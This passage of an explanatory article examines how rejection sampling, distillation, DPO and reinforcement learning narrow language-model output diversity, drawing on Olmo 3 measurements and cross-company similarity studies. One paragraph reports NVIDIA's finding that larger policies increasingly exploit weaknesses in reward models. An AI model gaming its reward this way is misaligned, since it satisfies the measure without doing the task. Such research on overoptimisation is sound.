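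Tencent's filter could also cause narrowing across prompts. An answer had to be correct, and another language model had to approve the reasoning. The developers also favoured questions on which the sampled answers agreed. If a filter required four correct answers out of four, a question that the policy gets right 90% of the time would pass 66% of the time, and one that it gets right half the time would pass only 6% of the time. Tencent preferred agreement but didn't require it, so the effect should be weaker but in the same direction. This preference makes lucky guesses less likely to survive, but it also loses hard questions.

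MintAct's developers corrected an imbalance of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train one specialist for each of four domains, and a judge model kept about 37,800 successful attempts on phones, 21,000 on desktop computers, 7,000 on websites and 24,000 at visual tool use. Without reweighting, websites would have supplied 8% of the data. The developers gave each domain a quarter of the training mixture, so a website attempt counted more than five times as much as a phone attempt. This preserves variety across domains but doesn't affect which tasks within a domain remain in the data.

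Other developers use reinforcement learning to improve their supervised data before the main run. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to this data and calls the process a feedback loop. In *GLM-5* (2026), the supervised data also draw on specialist reinforcement learning and rejection sampling. A habit that succeeds in a trial run can therefore spread to the final model through the dataset, even though the two models do not share weights after training begins.

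### From keeping winners to copying specialists

Several developers in 2026 combined specialists without selecting winning answers at all. In *on-policy distillation*, the general model, or student, writes an answer, and a specialist teacher scores every token of it. If π_S is the student and π_T the teacher, a token's score is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

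If the teacher gives a word a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the score is 0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the figures are reversed, the score is −0.69 and training makes the word less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the word has no direct effect on training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using distillation to merge more than ten specialists, in order to avoid the losses that often come from averaging weights or training on all tasks together. Answers are still ranked, but within each specialist's reinforcement learning. A student that matched its teachers perfectly would have the relevant specialist's output distribution on each kind of prompt. Distillation can therefore pass on a specialist's narrowness, and nothing in the objective restores answers that the specialist has stopped giving.

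NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports two rounds of distillation. Some of the second round's teachers started from the first round's student, while others were carried over unchanged. The developers found that they could not simply combine teachers trained on very different supervised data. They suspect that the student's answers differed too much from such teachers' training data to be scored reliably, a problem that reward models also have. A short period of supervised training on the teachers' data reduced the mismatch.

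For a later model, NVIDIA started the student and most of its teachers from the same reinforcement learning checkpoint. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores still peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell. NVIDIA split distillation into a first stage of 30 steps, weighted towards skills that improve quickly, and a second stage of 40 steps for slower ones. It also sent 5% of the prompts in the first stage, and 10% in the second, to a frozen copy of the student taken at the start of that stage. This copy works like a reference model, and NVIDIA replaced it between the stages, so it followed the policy as training progressed.

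The same two reports also discuss overoptimisation. NVIDIA's developers write that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no such increase with policy size in their simulations, which used policies of at most 6 billion parameters. The NVIDIA developers add that judges which reason before scoring reduce the problem without removing it, and they responded by building a larger judge. For the later model, they also stopped comparing the policy's answers with each other and instead compared each one with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. In the theory of repeated preference training, fixed opponents make concentration less likely, but comparisons with them separate good answers less sharply once the policy beats them easily.

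Developers disagree about how long to train on a fixed set of answers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model for personal devices, recommends about one pass through each dataset, partly "to maintain entropy". For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA kept its older problem sets but had newer models from other companies write new solutions. Reasoning scores largely levelled off after one pass through DeepSeek V4 Pro's solutions, but Kimi K3's solutions continued to help over several passes. Scores can rise while outputs become less varied, so the Kimi K3 result doesn't count against limiting passes to maintain entropy.

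### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after every training stage, which lets outsiders see where its outputs narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programs, stories and questions about contested values. The reasoning line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the instruction line learned from about 2.2 million examples drawn from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Six further models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

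The table shows changes in the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a share of the base model's figure.

| Line | After supervised training | Added by DPO | Added by reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruction | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The first two lines lost variety at different stages but ended up almost equally varied. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep early loss in the reasoning line to its two teachers, whose answers probably resemble each other. This fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that supervised training, given enough data, makes a model's outputs roughly as varied as the answers it learns from.

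The instruction line's supervised training, however, started from the reasoning line's supervised model, not the base model. That model retained only 38% of the base model's variety, and the instruction line's training raised the figure to 62%. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery. Ordinary training on more varied data restored some of the missing variety, which is encouraging for developers who have already narrowed a model. Because the two lines are not independent, directly comparing their supervised stages is misleading.

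DPO's effect on diversity was almost six times as large in the instruction line as in the reasoning line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the reasoning line because little was left to remove. The instruction line also trained on different pairs, some from longer conversations and some labelled by GPT models, so here too either the starting point or the data could explain the difference.

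The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept most of their variety partly because training had changed them little. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the instruction model and 93% for the reasoning model. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. The type of reward also seemed to matter. The model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

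Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning models gave similar answers because they wrote out their reasoning first. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before each answer. Accuracy fell, by up to 32% on some tasks, but the answers did not become more varied on average. They conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the weights and that changes at answer time alone cannot reverse it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since it tested only one such change.

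Olmo 3 went through each training stage once, and each figure comes from a single training run. The study can therefore show at which stages diversity fell in this family of models, but not what a second round of DPO would do or whether the same stages in a different order would have led to the same level of diversity.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

To separate the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones, Karouzos and colleagues compared the mean distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, D_a, with the distance between the correct ones only, D_c. The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is then

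$$\frac{D_c(\text{base}) - D_c(\text{trained})}{D_a(\text{base}) - D_a(\text{trained})}$$

Suppose training lowers D_a from 0.30 to 0.10 and D_c from 0.20 to 0.10. Half of the loss remains when only correct answers count, and the other half came from removing mistakes. The figure was 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), and less than 10% for HumanEval.

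These percentages are approximate because the averages for the base model and the trained models can cover different problems. D_c is defined only for prompts with at least two correct answers, which a weak model mostly gets on easy problems. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the averages understate both the base model's variety and the narrowing.

The low figure for HumanEval also depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which show how the code is structured, and found that the reasoning model's programs were much more alike than the base model's. The two distances they quote, 0.53 and 0.89, come from different sets of problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, text embeddings may miss a change in structure that matters to someone looking for an alternative solution.

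Variety among answers is useful in *majority voting*, where a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is taken as final. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to the reasoning model's. This comparison exaggerates the effect of narrowing, because a model that is right 93% of the time can gain at most 7 points. A fairer comparison uses algebra problems on which a model trained only by reinforcement learning and the reasoning model with its reasoning suppressed both got about 49% right. The first had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the second gained 7. On TruthfulQA, where many questions are likely to elicit a common misconception, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

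### How similar companies' models are

Switching to another company's model gives a user more variety only if the two models answer differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

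Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but note that this is only a reference for the scale. Two descriptions of a phone case will share vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the similarity between pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The lower end of the range between companies is thus about what one would expect from answers with different ideas. Still, the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

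The best-known example in the original paper is a request for a metaphor about time. According to Jiang and colleagues, the answers form two groups on a two-dimensional plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

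| Comparison | Share of newer models' answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river. In a set of older models' answers that Jiang and colleagues supplied, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving.

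Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the answers do not form two groups, but this correction hardly makes the models look more varied, because one image dominates the output of three competing companies and the many alternatives are rare. Their stronger objection is that time is an unusual topic. Of the 12 topics they tested, it produced the most similar answers within each model, so it is a poor guide to open-ended requests in general.

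Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people may well choose the river too. Wenger and Kenett (2026) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), they found that answers from different language models resembled each other substantially more than people's answers did, even after correcting for how the answers were structured. This comparison is better evidence that models are unusually alike than any fixed similarity threshold, though creativity tests cover only a small part of what users ask for.

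A narrowed policy may still give unusual answers some probability, and users can bring them out with a suitable prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied by embedding measures. This is compatible with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at answer time alone cannot solve the narrowing.

None of these measurements shows that preference training made the companies' models alike. The models also learn from overlapping text, and Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with other models' output as possible causes. Training records from 2026 document a more direct route to similarity. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on solutions written by Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, and refreshed its chat data with answers from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma. Olmo 3's reasoning models also learned from other developers' models.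 Training on answers selected by a competitor's judge passes on that judge's preferences.

A small experiment suggests why this could matter over time. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, pooled the text they generated, and retrained them on it for ten rounds. A single model predicted real text best at first, but four models did best when averaged over all ten rounds. The advantage of using several models was greater when the models were larger. The experiment used no judge, and in its main version the models generated text by searching for likely continuations, which speeds up the loss of rare material. In a loop with a judge, separate models would help preserve variety only if their judges also differed.
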